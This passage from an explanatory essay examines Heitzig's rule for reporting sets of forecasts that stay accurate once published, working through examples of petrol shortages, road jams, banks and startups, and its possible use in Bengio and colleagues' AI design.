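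This interval can be wide even when only one forecast is accurate. For petrol shortages, the baseline is 0.2 and the accurate forecast is 0.4, so the system reports "0.2 to 0.4". After that report, the true risk is at least 0.3, because readers raise it that far even if they act on the lowest value. The lower half of the interval is therefore too low once published, as a baseline forecast would be.

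The answer is even less informative when people react against the forecast. Heitzig's result about intervals doesn't cover this case, but we can apply the same procedure to the road. Without an answer, the risk of a jam is 0.9, and announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.45. Every forecast between 0.45 and 0.9 leads to a risk between 0.45 and 0.675, so the interval stops growing and the system reports "0.45 to 0.9". A forecast of 0.6 would be exactly right and much more useful to a driver.

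The answer shrinks to one number if the forecast has no influence. Under the conditions for intervals, it also shrinks to one number if the baseline is accurate, as with the safe bank, whose baseline is 0.1. When only one forecast is accurate, reporting a set therefore loses precision unnecessarily. A set is more useful when there may be several accurate forecasts, or when nobody knows how many there are.

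Even then, someone has to choose the rule. In Heitzig's startup example, the baseline is 0.4, and the smallest set contains the accurate forecast of 0.1 but not those of 0.8 and 0.9. A second version of the rule requires the set to include every accurate forecast, which gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Investors could react very differently to the two answers. Heitzig calls the choice between them "a real modelling decision", but designers would make it before they knew which company the question was about.

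Heitzig also suggests using the rule as a criterion in the selection step of Bengio and colleagues' design, although that design publishes one forecast and the rule produces a set. A network would predict what follows each possible answer, and a separate search would find the set. Developers could train the network on ordinary outcomes, provided that no training signal passed back through the search. But they would observe an outcome only for the answer the system published, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate what would follow the others.
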